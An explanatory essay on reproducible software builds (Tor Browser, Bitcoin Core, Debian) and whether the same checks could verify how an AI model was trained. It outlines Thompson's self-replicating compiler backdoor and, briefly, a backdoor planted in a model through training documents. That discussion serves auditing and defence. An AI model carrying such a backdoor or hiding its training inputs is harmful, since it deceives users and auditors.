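# Reproducible software builds as a precedent for verifying how an AI model was trained

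## What a reproducible build shows, and the same claim about a model

A software build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it with the same source code, environment and instructions and get bit-for-bit identical output. Developers make builds reproducible so that outsiders can check whether a program offered for download came from the published code. Researchers have since tried to create the same kind of check for AI models, in which a developer declares the data, code and settings used to train a model and someone else tries to confirm that they produced the released model.

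The check is already routine for some software but new for models. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer has independently verified more than 2,672 builds of the tools for the Go programming language, and every one matched. In *OPEN-1B* (September 2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues presented what they call the first fully auditable open-source language model. Their company, Gensyn, trained it so that outsiders could recheck the work.

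Both kinds of check test a derivation claim: that a program or model was made from the inputs its developer declared and nothing else.

### Why published source is not enough

Programmers write software as source code, which is readable text in a language such as C. A processor cannot run that text, so a compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into a file of machine instructions called the binary. The toolchain is all the software used in this translation, including the compiler and libraries of ready-made code that many programs share. Recovering the source from the binary is much harder than compiling it, and a small malicious change is easy to hide among the instructions. Reproducible Builds, the non-profit project that popularized the practice, cites a 2014 talk in which Mike Perry and Seth Schoen explained that changing one bit can be enough to open a program to remote attack.

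Most users install binaries that a vendor, a Linux distribution or an app store built for them. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) points out that these users usually cannot confirm that a binary corresponds to its source. A reviewer can therefore read all the published code, find nothing wrong, and still run a program that someone altered on the build server. In December 2020 the public learned that attackers had injected malicious code into SolarWinds' product Orion while the company was building it. The breach that followed reached several branches of the US government. The paper opens its case for reproducible builds with this attack, but adds that the remedy works only where the source is widely available, so it does not cover closed products.

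Attackers can also target the compiler. In 2015 someone added malicious code to Xcode, Apple's kit for writing iPhone apps, and put the modified installers on a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers who used them shipped infected apps without knowing it. Reproducible Builds argues that recompiling those apps with a clean compiler would have made the extra code easy to see.

People compare files using a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing any bit of the file changes the result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people with equal hashes can assume they have the same file. A hash alone doesn't show where the file came from. If an attacker replaces a binary before the vendor computes the hash, the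 hash on the download page will match the tampered file. In a reproducible build, the hash is useful only if a second person builds the program from the source and gets the same hash.

### The definition, piece by piece

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible when any party with the same source, environment and instructions "can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The artifacts are the build's main products.

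The software's authors or distributors decide what counts as the build environment. According to Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?*, it includes at least the tools and their versions, and may also include the operating system, the build folder, the timezone and the name of the user who runs the build. The party under scrutiny therefore sets the terms, but the terms are public, and a long list of special conditions makes the claim less impressive and the rebuild more work. The project advises keeping the list short. It does not expect the same bytes in all situations, since a newer compiler with better optimizations will produce different output.

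Lamb and Zacchiroli define the requirement more strictly. Once people agree on the exact source and build dependencies, every build must give identical artifacts "no matter the environment". A program that builds identically only in one particular folder passes the project's test if its developers declare the folder, but fails the stricter one. This difference is mostly a nuisance for software but serious for models, because a developer could list a particular graphics processor as part of the declared environment, and then only people who own that processor could repeat the run.

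Anyone may rebuild the software, including people the distributor would not have chosen. In practice they need the source and detailed instructions, including the dependencies (Drexel, 2025), as well as tools they can obtain. A rebuilder is a party independent of the distributor who repeats the build and publishes whether the output matched. A build can be reproducible even if nobody has tried to reproduce it, because the definition concerns what people could do. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), therefore uses a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a result that someone has independently reproduced.

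Only the specified artifacts have to match. They include executables, packages and disk images, and normally exclude build logs, which contain times and machine names that differ from run to run.

### A small program, built twice

Suppose Ines writes a short C program, *tidecalc*, that prints the times of high tide. She publishes the source, the compiler version, the build command, and her binary with its hash. Tomas, a stranger, installs the same compiler, runs the command on his own computer, and gets exactly the same hash. He now knows that this compiler produces the posted binary from this source. If someone had added code to Ines's binary on her build machine, his clean build would not have matched it.

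In the next version, Ines makes the program print its build date. She uses C's built-in macro `__DATE__`, which the compiler replaces with the current date. She builds on 3 March and gets a hash that begins 91b0. Tomas builds on 5 March and gets one that begins e46a. The machine instructions are the same in both files, but the stored date differs by one character, so the hashes are completely different. Tomas cannot tell from the hashes whether the difference comes from a backdoor or a date, so he has to open both files. If he had built on the same day as Ines, the hashes would have matched and neither of them would have noticed the problem.

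The Linux kernel embeds timestamps in three places, according to Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds*, and Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* names timestamps as the largest source of mismatches between builds. It recommends dropping the date or taking it from the source, for example from the changelog, because anyone can build old software later, so the build date identifies nothing useful. If a tool requires a date, the builder can supply a fixed one with the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` setting. More generally, according to Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment*, developers either make an aspect of the environment irrelevant to the output or make it available to whoever wants to rebuild. Recording the exact versions and settings for this purpose is called environment capture.

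The evidence improves with more rebuilders. Each can publish an attestation, a signed statement that the signer built a file with a given hash from specific source code in a specific environment. If rebuilders report different hashes, Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that the hash reported by at least half of them may be the one to trust. That rule protects users only while most rebuilders are honest and their tools are sound. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, all the hashes match and every copy contains the backdoor. Ken Thompson described that possibility in his 1984 Turing lecture. One known answer is to rebuild the suspect compiler by way of a second, trusted one and compare the results, which also requires reproducible output.

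### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a fixed structure of calculations and a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the calculations produce. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well.

The training data is also called the corpus. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Open-1B's training run used 400 billion tokens. The training code feeds the tokens to the model in batches, and processing one batch is called a step. In the main phase of Open-1B's training, each batch held 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

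Within a step the model predicts the next token at every position in the batch, and the code computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the predictions were. The code then works out the gradient, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

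where the learning rate is a small number that sets how far each step moves. Open-1B uses a more elaborate rule, AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and scales each change by them. To stop a run and resume it exactly, an engineer therefore has to save those averages as well as the weights. Such a saved state is a checkpoint. Gensyn published one for every 100 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps. The weights after the last step are the finished model, or at least the base model that later training refines.

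Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before a training run, such as the learning rate and the batch size. One of them, the seed, is the starting number for the run's random number generator. Open-1B uses the seed 42, which determines everything random in the run, including the initial weights and the order of the documents.

Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an early difference affects every later step. Removing one document has the same effect, because Open-1B's data loader joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of fixed length. A missing document shifts the contents of every later piece from that source mix. Two runs on almost the same corpus will end with weights that differ nearly everywhere, and nobody can tell by comparing the weights which document was missing.

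### The two side by side

| | Software build | Training run | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source code | Data and training code | A team can review code line by line; nobody will read the 332 million documents in Open-1B's mix |
| Toolchain | Compiler and libraries | Framework, numerical kernels (the routines that do the matrix arithmetic), drivers | A compiler mainly translates; kernels do billions of rounded calculations |
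| Instructions | Build scripts and flags | Hyperparameters, seed, number of steps | Training uses random numbers by design |
| Environment | Operating system, folder, clock, timezone | Library versions, type and number of processors, the network between them | Hardware seldom leaves a mark on a binary; it often changes the last digits of a weight |
| Artifact | Binary | Weights | Both are hard to read, the weights far more so |
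| Effort to repeat | Usually one computer | For Open-1B, 48 graphics processors for 27.8 days | Few outsiders can afford a complete rerun |

The table flatters the comparison in one respect, because it gives training a single "source". Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what jointly determines a trained model:

1. the training code, including the parts that load data, tokenize it, compute the loss and apply the optimizer;
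2. the training dataset;
3. the hyperparameters, including seeds;
4. the random numbers that the run actually drew, which depend on how the cluster scheduled its work as well as on the seed;
5. the software toolchain, down to compiler versions;
6. the hardware, including the processor design, its driver and the connections between machines.

Elsewhere Hatta adds the initial weights, or the seed that generated them. Someone who holds only the code, or only the dataset, cannot reconstruct the model. Hatta argues that this person also cannot check that the released weights came from the procedure the developer disclosed. The fifth and sixth items belong on the list because different machines round the results of arithmetic in different places.

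Some developers already record most of these items. For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a set of language models trained on Polish text from before 1918, the developers hashed each of the 298,102 documents they collected. They saved a report for every cleaning step, with its parameters and the hash of the script that ran, and a manifest for every training run, with the seed, the configuration, the hashes of the data and tokenizer files, and the versions of libraries and drivers. With such a record, an auditor, meaning a party who checks a training run, knows exactly which inputs to use when repeating the run. But the record is still the developer's own account, and an outsider can check whether the weights came from those files only by redoing some of the computation.

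### A model with documents left out

Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million documents, and some publishers then withdraw permission for 40,000 of them. The developer releases a new model and says it trained this one from scratch on the remaining documents. The publishers have the new model's weights, the developer's claim, and perhaps a list of hashes for the remaining documents.

Checking the list is the easy part, since each publisher can hash its own documents and look for matches. But changing any bit of a document changes its hash, so this check would miss a copy of the same article with different line breaks. The auditor needs the text itself to search for near copies.

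The list could also be accurate but have little to do with the weights. The developer might have put the withdrawn documents back in for the real run. More plausibly, it might have saved money by training the old model's weights a little further on the reduced corpus, keeping whatever the old model had learned from the 40,000 documents. A complete rebuild would settle both questions. The auditor generates the initial weights from the declared seed, runs every step on the declared corpus with the declared toolchain, and hashes the final weights. If the hash matches the released model's, the withdrawn documents cannot have entered by any undeclared route, whatever the developer did on its own machines, because the auditor's run had no such route and produced the same billions of numbers.

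That argument depends on the word "declared", because a declared input can itself derive from withdrawn documents. The developer may have kept the old tokenizer, which it built from a corpus that included those documents, or added practice text that the old model wrote. If it declares both files, the rebuild will match even though the withdrawn documents have influenced the new model. An auditor who wants the stronger conclusion has to ask where each input came from, just as Thompson's listeners had to ask where their compiler came from.

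A failed rebuild would prove less than a successful one. Tomas's mismatch came from a date, and a training run can differ for many more innocent reasons, such as rounding. Until someone finds the cause, a mismatch leaves the developer's claim unconfirmed.

A match would also prove nothing about how the new model behaves. It might still reproduce passages from a withdrawn book, because reviews that quote the book remain in the corpus. It might give false answers, or contain a backdoor that an attacker planted through one of the permitted documents, much as a faithful build of malicious source code produces a malicious program. Donaghy and colleagues concede that their audit does not remove a model's biases, but their claim that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" seems too strong. The auditor can be certain which documents went in, but nobody can yet work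 out from hundreds of billions of tokens how a model trained on them will behave. People find that out by testing the model, which does not require a rebuild. Testing cannot replace the rebuild either, since a model may have trained on a withdrawn book without ever reproducing a line of it.

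## Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser: releases that several people rebuild

In 2014, only two projects released software that outsiders could rebuild bit for bit, according to Schoen and Perry's *Why and How of Reproducible Builds*. One was Bitcoin, whose main program, Bitcoin Core, checks payments and holds the keys to its users' money. The other was Tor Browser, a version of Firefox that sends its traffic through the Tor anonymity network.

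Bitcoin's developers had several people compile their releases partly to protect themselves. Someone could use an altered copy of their program to steal a great deal of money, and the victims could not reverse the payments. Schoen and Perry point out that the public might blame the developer who compiled the release and not believe that someone had hacked that developer's computer. When several people compile the release separately and get the same file, none of them can have added anything alone.

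### Gitian: the same virtual machine for every builder

Bitcoin contributors wrote a tool called Gitian to give every builder the same environment. Gitian runs the build inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so the settings of the builder's real computer mostly don't affect the result. The builder supplies a text file called a descriptor. It names a release of Ubuntu (a Linux distribution), the packages to install, the source repositories and any other input files, and contains the script that compiles the program. Gitian starts a clean machine, runs the script, and returns the compiled program with a second descriptor that lists the version and hash of every package on the machine. The builder signs this second descriptor and posts it in a public repository, alongside those of other people who built the same release.

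Every Gitian machine has the same computer name, user name, build folder and tool versions, and Gitian gives programs a fixed time instead of the real one. Volunteers could run Gitian on the computers they already had.

### Why Tor Browser followed

Mike Perry adapted Gitian for Tor Browser 3.0 in 2013 and explained why in the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One*. He expected attackers to target the machines developers build software on, because one altered build with a valid signature could reach millions of computers in a single automatic update. Replying to a comment on the post, a project member noted that ordinary browser attacks work only against particular versions of the browser, operating system and processor, while an attacker who controls the build machine has to succeed only once.

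The usual precaution was to keep the build machine offline. Perry thought this no longer worked, since Stuxnet and Flame were designed to reach computers without a network connection. He also argued that browser makers could not isolate their build machines. The big vendors used profile-guided optimization, in which they compile the browser, run it on popular websites, and then compile it again using a record of which parts ran most. That record is an opaque file that depends on web pages strangers control, and it goes straight into the build. Perry predicted that even Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft would soon distribute state-sponsored malware. The altered copies of Xcode appeared two years later and the attack on SolarWinds seven years later, so he was right about the method of attack, although neither case involved a browser maker's own build machines.

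The work took all of Perry's development time for over two months, including nights and weekends. He had to compile Firefox on Linux for four combinations of operating system and processor, and he expected an ordinary Linux package to take far less work. He divided each build into three stages. The first built Tor and the libraries it depends on, the second built Firefox, and the third combined them with add-ons and translations.

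### What made two builds differ

Gitian's virtual machine removed some differences, and Perry had to find the rest himself. He described them in the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two*.

| What differed | How it got into the files | The fix |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Archives and build tools store the current time | Gitian supplies a fixed time through a tool called libfaketime |
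| Milliseconds | libfaketime did not fix fractions of a second, and Firefox wrote them into its supporting libraries | Set those fields to zero |
| Timezone | Tools read the builder's timezone | Set it to UTC for everyone |
| Build folder, kernel version, tool versions | Compilers and scripts copy them into their output | Gitian gives every machine the same ones |
| Computer name | Firefox stores it on a page of build information, and it sometimes leaked from the real computer | Patch Firefox |
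| File order | A Python function, `os.walk()`, lists files in whatever order the disk holds them | Sort the list |
| Sorting order | Alphabetical order depends on the computer's language settings | Give every builder the same plain setting |
| File permissions | The builder's default permissions end up in archives | Set the default, then reset the permissions inside each archive |
| Archive contents | The `zip` and `tar` programs vary the order and attributes of files | Run both through scripts that fix them |
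| Temporary signing keys | Firefox generated a random key to sign its cryptographic libraries, as the FIPS-140 standard requires | Leave the signatures out of the release |
| Three bytes in the Windows version | Perry did not know | Overwrite the bytes and recalculate the checksum |

The three Windows bytes may have come from uninitialised memory, which Schoen and Perry listed a year later among the problems in the tools for building Windows programs. A tool reserves memory and writes it to the file without filling it first, so the file includes whatever was there before. Perry overwrote the bytes without knowing their purpose, but he did it in a public script that every rebuilder runs, so an attacker could not have hidden anything in them.

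The temporary keys were a different problem because their randomness was deliberate. Perry removed the signatures made with them because he reasoned that someone able to alter the libraries on a running computer has many other ways to intercept encrypted data. He could not remove the signatures that Windows and macOS expect on programs, which only the holder of a secret key can make.

Gitian can run a build in a container, which is lighter than a full virtual machine and shares the host computer's kernel. Schoen and Perry also found that in this mode the processor type could affect the result through libgmp, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. For profile-guided optimization, they suggested publishing the profile as an official input so that everyone would compile with the same one. This would make the build repeatable, but people still could not read the profile, and Schoen and Perry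 left open whether tools could detect a malicious one.

Similar problems appeared years later in other parts of the toolchain. In the podcast *Reproducible Builds*, Carl Dong (2020) described his work on the Windows version of Bitcoin Core. Two builds differed in many places, and he learned little from inspecting the binaries, so he compared the intermediate files from each build. He traced the difference to the standard C++ library that comes with GCC, a widely used free compiler. The library file contained the same pieces in both builds, but a script in GCC 8 had packed them in whatever order the disk returned them. Perry had found the same fault in Firefox's packaging scripts in 2013. Dong also found a tool that named its output files after its own process number, which changes on every run, and a linker (the program that joins compiled pieces together) that ignored the setting meant to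 make its output repeatable.

Dong's advice to anyone stuck on such a problem was to look at Debian's patches, because Debian's developers had often solved it already.

### How an anonymous user could check a release

A user who wants to check a Tor Browser release begins by downloading the source code through Tor. The download looks like any other, so an attacker cannot tell who is checking the release. An attacker who knew could send clean code to the checkers and altered code to everybody else, or break into the checkers' computers.

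The user then compares the source with the project's public, signed repositories and runs Tor's scripts, which fetch and authenticate the remaining inputs. According to Schoen and Perry, some of these inputs, including GCC, the encryption library OpenSSL and Apple's developer files, have weak signatures or none. For these, Tor relied on SHA-256 hashes that it had checked by downloading the files from several points on the network. This check would expose a file altered for one victim, but not one that was already bad when its authors published it.

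After the build, the user computes the hashes and compares them with the list that Tor's builders signed. If the hashes differ, the user can report the mismatch under a pseudonym or through an anonymous account on the project's bug tracker. Users don't need to buy special hardware or software, because the Windows and Mac versions also compile on Linux.

Most people will never rebuild a release themselves, so they depend on the signatures of people who do. Perry wanted several builders to sign each release because an attacker could steal a single key. GPG, the standard signing program, could not check several signatures on one file, so users had to rename the signature files by hand and check them one at a time. Perry mentioned other places to publish the hashes, including the Bitcoin blockchain and the directory that the Tor network distributes to its users, but these were only ideas in 2013.

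In its post *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015*, the Tor Project later claimed that reproducible builds also give people less reason to pressure a release engineer into adding a backdoor, because others could discover it. This deterrent works only if outsiders rebuild the releases, or if whoever applies the pressure believes they might. One reader who could not build the browser asked the developers not to relax their own security. A project member answered that they still protected the build machines, but that no single machine could now compromise a release.

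### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Readers most often asked Perry about the Ubuntu packages that his build relied on, and about the attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Developers write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile each new version. Thompson showed how an attacker can exploit this:

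1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler compiles that program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source. Whenever the compiler compiles itself, it puts both pieces back in.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and deletes both additions from the source.

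From then on, the published source of the compiler and the login program is clean. Compiling the clean compiler source with the infected binary produces another infected binary, so matching rebuilds do not expose the attack.

The infected program can be something other than the compiler. Schoen and Perry described a demonstration in which a small addition to the Linux kernel inserted malicious code into source files only when the compiler read them. Text editors and hashing tools received the original files, and nothing on the disk changed, so a builder could have checked the hash of every source file and of the compiler and found nothing wrong.

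David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives the best-known reply. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler binary, *s* is its published source, and *T* is a compiler from an unrelated group of developers.

1. Compile *s* with *A*, and confirm that the result is *A* again.
2. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *X*.
3. Compile *s* with *X*. Call the result *Y*.
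4. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

*X* will not have the same bytes as *A*, because *T* produces different machine instructions. But if *T* compiles faithfully, *X* does what the source *s* specifies, so it will compile any program exactly as a clean *A* would. Compiling *s* with *X* gives *Y*, and compiling *s* with *A* gives *A*, so a clean *A* must be identical to *Y*. If *A* contains Thompson's attack, *Y* lacks it and the files differ. One reader of Perry's post asked whether an infected compiler could compile itself without inserting the attack. It could, but its output would then not match the infected binary, so the first step would catch it.

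The method works only if the compiler is deterministic, because otherwise *Y* could differ from *A* without any tampering. *T* may contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the compilation of *s*. In a comment under Perry's first post, a reader identifying himself as Wheeler reported that he had demonstrated the method on GCC and on a maliciously altered Lisp compiler.

The project replied that the method would not be enough for Tor, because malware could move between the compiler and other packages on the build machine. Tor would have to apply double-compiling to a compiler, a kernel and a small operating system together, on several systems. The reply called this "Not an impossible task, but certainly a large one." An easier first step was to build the toolchain on several Linux distributions and compare the results, which would force an attacker to compromise all of them.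 Perry also suggested compiling on different types of processor, because an attack made of machine code for one type would not run on another.

### Why Bitcoin Core replaced Gitian with Guix

Dong objected to Gitian because its build environment was not fixed. A Gitian build begins by downloading and upgrading Ubuntu packages, which are binaries that somebody else compiled. The available packages change from month to month, so Gitian could not dependably recreate an environment it had recorded. Tor had run into this problem in 2013. Perry stopped using Gitian's record of installed packages because the packages varied too often, and he expected old releases to remain rebuildable only as long as Ubuntu's updates did not change the output.

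Guix is a Linux distribution and a package manager, a program that installs other software. For each package it has a recipe that specifies the source code, the build commands and the other packages needed. All the recipes are in one repository, so developers can fix the version of every tool by naming a single point in the repository's version history. The command `guix time-machine` then gives the builder the tools as they were at that point. Guix also let more people take part, because its build needs little more than a fairly recent Linux kernel. Dong had struggled to run Gitian on his own Linux distribution.

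dongcarl (2021), in *Guix Release Transition Plan for 22.0*, to use the name under which Dong posts, allowed 17 weeks for the change. He scheduled about nine weeks of fixes and testing, a rehearsal with volunteers, a second rehearsal of the whole release process, and at least four weeks for surprises. He warned the volunteers that a build could take a day or two. When Bitcoin Core (2021) released version 22.0 in September, its release notes announced that the binaries now came from Guix.

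The preparations exposed a risk of pinning. The Gitian builds used version 8 of GCC, while the Guix builds used version 9. In April the developer MarcoFalke pointed out that version 9 had a known bug involving `memcmp`, the routine that compares two blocks of memory. Dong considered a newer version that contained the fix and then proposed going back to version 8. If nobody had noticed the bug, everyone would have built the same faulty program and all the hashes would have matched. Developers also have to update the pinned tools from time to time. In February 2026 they discussed such an update in *guix: update time-machine*, and the reviewer hebasto posted the hashes of his own build with the new tools.

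Guix also offered a way to reduce the number of binaries that a builder has to trust, a process known as bootstrapping. The plan that Dong described in 2020 starts from about 500 bytes of machine code, small enough to check by hand, that turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. The builder uses this program to make a tool that handles a small subset of C, then works up through a larger subset, full C and the Tiny C Compiler to GCC, which can compile everything else. Every step after the first starts from source code that people can read, so the builder doesn't need an existing compiler binary, which could be infected like Thompson's. Somebody still has to review all that source, as Dong acknowledged. The builder also needs a working computer and kernel to run the first step, so an infected kernel like the one in Schoen and Perry's demonstration remains a threat.

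Few builders need to go through the whole chain each time. Guix normally downloads ready-made binaries, called substitutes, and builds everything from the seed only if the user asks. The signed hashes don't show which method a signer used. But if one trustworthy builder starts from the seed, refuses all substitutes and gets the same hashes as everyone else, the others can conclude that the substitutes added nothing to the release.

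### How guix.sigs records who built what

Bitcoin Core collects the results in a public repository called guix.sigs. Each version has a folder, which contains a folder for each signer. According to Bitcoin Core's description of the repository, a signer's folder contains lists of SHA-256 hashes and a separate signature for each list. A list and its signature together are the signer's attestation. Anyone can add results by submitting a signing key and the signed lists.

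Windows and macOS expect programs to carry signatures that rebuilders cannot generate, because they do not have the secret keys. Bitcoin Core therefore divides the work into two stages. In the first, everyone compiles the program without these signatures and publishes the hashes. The people who hold the keys then sign the Windows and Mac programs and distribute the signatures as ordinary files. In the second stage, all builders attach those files, as declared inputs, to their own copies and publish a second list of hashes, which covers every binary on the download page.

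An ordinary computer is enough to rebuild Bitcoin Core. Kaburu, in *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide*, describes building version 31.0, which Chow (2026) announced in April in *Bitcoin Core v31.0 Released*. Kaburu recommends 16 gigabytes of memory and at least 50 gigabytes of free disk space, and estimates that building the Linux and Windows versions takes four to eight hours on a computer with eight processor cores. A rebuilder who follows the guide may be less independent than their signature suggests. Kaburu tells newcomers to set up Guix with files from fanquake, a Bitcoin Core developer who announced version 31.1 in July. Newcomers can read those files first, but anyone who doesn't is relying on one of the people whose release they are checking. The guide's build command also allows Guix to download substitutes.

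No fixed number of people has to sign a release. Until version 22.0 most users relied on one release key. Since then, according to Bitcoin Core's *Verify Binaries*, each user has decided which signers to trust. In *Threshold signing for releases*, a discussion from January 2021, the developer laanwj had pointed out a drawback of such a system, which is that users have to decide for themselves how many signatures they require, and whose. Many of the regular signers have never contributed code, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *the core issue beneath the binary verifying trust*. A submission to the repository from May 2021 was number 10, and Kaburu's in April 2026 was number 2,400. These numbers don't show how many people take part, since one person can submit several attestations for the same release.

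When someone submits hashes, an automated program posts a table comparing them with everyone else's. The table shows an X where the signer did not build a version and a different symbol where the hashes disagree. Developers can also compare one person's results with all the others. *guix: Fixes to guix-{attest,verify}* (achow101, 2021) added this feature to make a lone mismatch easier to spot. A signature on a different list of hashes does not verify against the official list, so a signer who got different hashes does not accidentally vouch for the release. People then have to find the cause of the mismatch.

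A mismatch can have a trivial cause. willcl-ark (2025), in *guix: warn SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH set*, reported that the second stage could produce different files if a builder's computer already had a value for `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, the setting that supplies a fixed date, and proposed a warning for builders who had left it set. One mismatch among many matches therefore usually points to the builder's computer, but a hacked release would look the same if only one person had built it cleanly. Somebody has to open the files, as Dong did with the C++ library, to tell the two cases apart.

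Bitcoin Magazine gives the signatures too much credit when it calls this process the antidote to Thompson's attack. The protection comes from the small seed, the readable steps between it and GCC, and builders who actually follow those steps.

### Pinning and bootstrapping a training toolchain

A developer could pin the toolchain of a training run in the same way, by publishing the hash of the exact version of each component. The developers of Wieszcz-XIX already record the versions. Building those tools from source would be harder.

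| Component | Can an auditor rebuild it from source? |
|---|---|
| Training code and framework, such as PyTorch | Yes, including the C++ compiler and the Python interpreter they need |
| Compiler for code that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) | AMD's, yes; NVIDIA publishes no source for the tool that produces the final machine code |
| GPU kernels (the matrix routines) | Open ones, yes; NVIDIA's main libraries, cuBLAS and cuDNN, no |
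| Driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU | AMD's Linux driver, yes; for NVIDIA's, only the part that runs inside the Linux kernel |
| Firmware, the software stored on or loaded into the GPU itself | No; manufacturers supply it as signed binaries |

With Guix or a similar tool, an auditor could bootstrap everything in the first row from a small seed, much as Bitcoin Core's builders can. But most developers train on NVIDIA hardware, where the chain of builds would reach files that only NVIDIA can compile. Even Open-1B depended on a proprietary numerical library.

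Bitcoin Core already handles one closed component of this kind. Building the Mac version requires Apple's software development kit, which Apple distributes to people with a developer account. The project publishes the expected hash, and each builder checks their copy against it. Dong's scripts made the kit much easier to unpack, but nobody outside Apple can compile it. Auditors could handle a closed GPU library in the same way. If several of them obtained it separately and the hashes matched, they would know that nobody had given one of them a special copy, but not what the library does. If it altered the arithmetic in a particular training run, it would make the same alterations when the auditors repeated the run.

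A builder who distrusts Apple can leave out the Mac version and still attest to the Linux and Windows ones, which is why Kaburu's guide treats the kit as optional. An auditor who distrusts a GPU manufacturer can't do the same when the whole training run used its GPUs.

Wheeler's method would in principle help with closed kernels, since an auditor could repeat the calculations with an independent library and compare the results. However, it relies on two untampered compilers producing compilers that behave identically, and two untampered matrix routines can give different results. They may add the same numbers in a different order, and because computers round after each addition, the sums may differ in their last digits. An auditor comparing hashes could not tell that difference from tampering. Developers would first have to specify the order of every operation and then use kernels that follow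 it, which rules out many of the fastest ones.

Firmware is the hardest component to check. Thompson observed in 1984 that an attacker could use the same trick in a processor's microcode, the lowest level of its instructions, and that such bugs become harder to detect the lower they are. Bitcoin Core's builders also run closed firmware, but they can get identical files on machines from different manufacturers. An attacker would therefore have to compromise the firmware on all of those machines in a way that produced the same change. If a training run can be repeated exactly only on the GPU model the developer used, every auditor has to run firmware from the same manufacturer as the developer.

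## Debian: rebuilding a whole distribution

Debian is a complete Linux operating system whose volunteers package tens of thousands of programs, most of them written by other people. Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser, by contrast, are single programs whose developers decided to make their builds reproducible. Each Debian package has a maintainer, who adapts the program to Debian and uploads its source. In August 2013 the developer Jérémy Bobbio, known as Lunar, organised a session at Debian's annual conference about making every package reproducible. Most maintainers had not asked for this, and in early 2015 Bobbio still described it as a priority for very few of Debian's contributors.

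### Testing packages without asking their maintainers

Volunteers could start without the maintainers because Debian's sources are public and all its packages build through the same tools. They first rebuilt the collection in September 2013, and 24% of the packages came out identical. By January 2014 the figure was 67%, after changes to dpkg, the program that assembles packages, and to the helper scripts that most packages use. Edge (2015) reported in *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds* that more than 80% of packages, over 17,000, built reproducibly with an experimental toolchain. The volunteers had also changed the build tools for Java, Python, R and Haskell, mostly to deal with timestamps and the order of file names. Each of these changes fixed many packages without any work by their maintainers.

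The remaining packages needed individual patches, which the volunteers wrote and sent to the maintainers or to the programs' original authors. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026), a Debian member who has worked on the project since 2014, counted 4,347 fixed reproducibility bugs and 262 patches still waiting. The constant rebuilding also exposed many packages that no longer compiled.

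Maintainers benefit from making their packages reproducible. According to the Debian Wiki, a maintainer who reorganises a package's build scripts can rebuild the package and confirm that the program has not changed. Reproducible packages also make updates smaller.

Edge thought in 2015 that a fully reproducible Debian 9 was within reach. When Debian 9 came out in 2017, 93.2% of its packages passed the project's tests. Debian 12 reached 96.9% in 2023. The share had risen by 43 points in the first four months, but it rose by less than four points in the six years between those two releases, although the collection grew by thousands of packages in that time.

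### What a .buildinfo file contains

Gitian gave every builder of a release the same virtual machine. Debian's machines compile packages every day with whatever tool versions are current, so no single machine image would suit every build. Instead, a dpkg program called dpkg-genbuildinfo automatically records the environment of each build in a `.buildinfo` text file. Debian's *deb-buildinfo* defines the file's fields.

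| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `Format` | The version of the file format, currently 1.0 |
| `Source`, `Version` | The name and version of the source package |
| `Binary` | The packages that the build produced, since one source can yield several |
| `Architecture` | The processor types that the packages run on, or `all` for files such as documentation that work on any of them |
| `Binary-Only-Changes` | The changelog entry, if Debian recompiled the package without changing its source |
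| `Checksums-Md5`, `-Sha1`, `-Sha256` | The size and hash of each file in the build; only SHA-256 is strong enough to rely on |
| `Build-Origin` | The distribution the package comes from |
| `Build-Architecture` | The processor type for which the build system was set up |
| `Build-Date` | When the build took place |
| `Build-Kernel-Version` | The kernel version, only if the builder asks for it, because it can reveal sensitive information |
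| `Build-Path` | The build folder; Debian includes it only if it is inside `/build/` |
| `Build-Tainted-By` | Warnings, for example that the machine had libraries installed outside the packaging system |
| `Installed-Build-Depends` | The exact version of every installed package that might affect the build, including the dependencies of dependencies |
| `Environment` | The environment variables known to affect builds, with their values |

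`Installed-Build-Depends` identifies the toolchain, and the SHA-256 hashes identify the result a rebuilder should get. The builder can also sign the whole file.

A rebuilder has to recreate only part of the build environment, so the file deliberately omits many details of the build machine. Debian's release team publishes a list of things that are allowed to differ between the official build machines and a rebuilder's, including the clock, the processor model, the number of cores, the memory, the kernel version and the order of files on disk. If one of these changes the output, the package needs fixing.

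### Keeping the old tools

A list of exact versions helps with rebuilding only if people can still download them. Debian's ordinary servers carry only recent packages, so the project keeps old ones in a separate archive, snapshot.debian.org, organised by date. In 2015 the tool srebuild used this archive to find a date on which every version in a `.buildinfo` file was available, then built the package with those versions.

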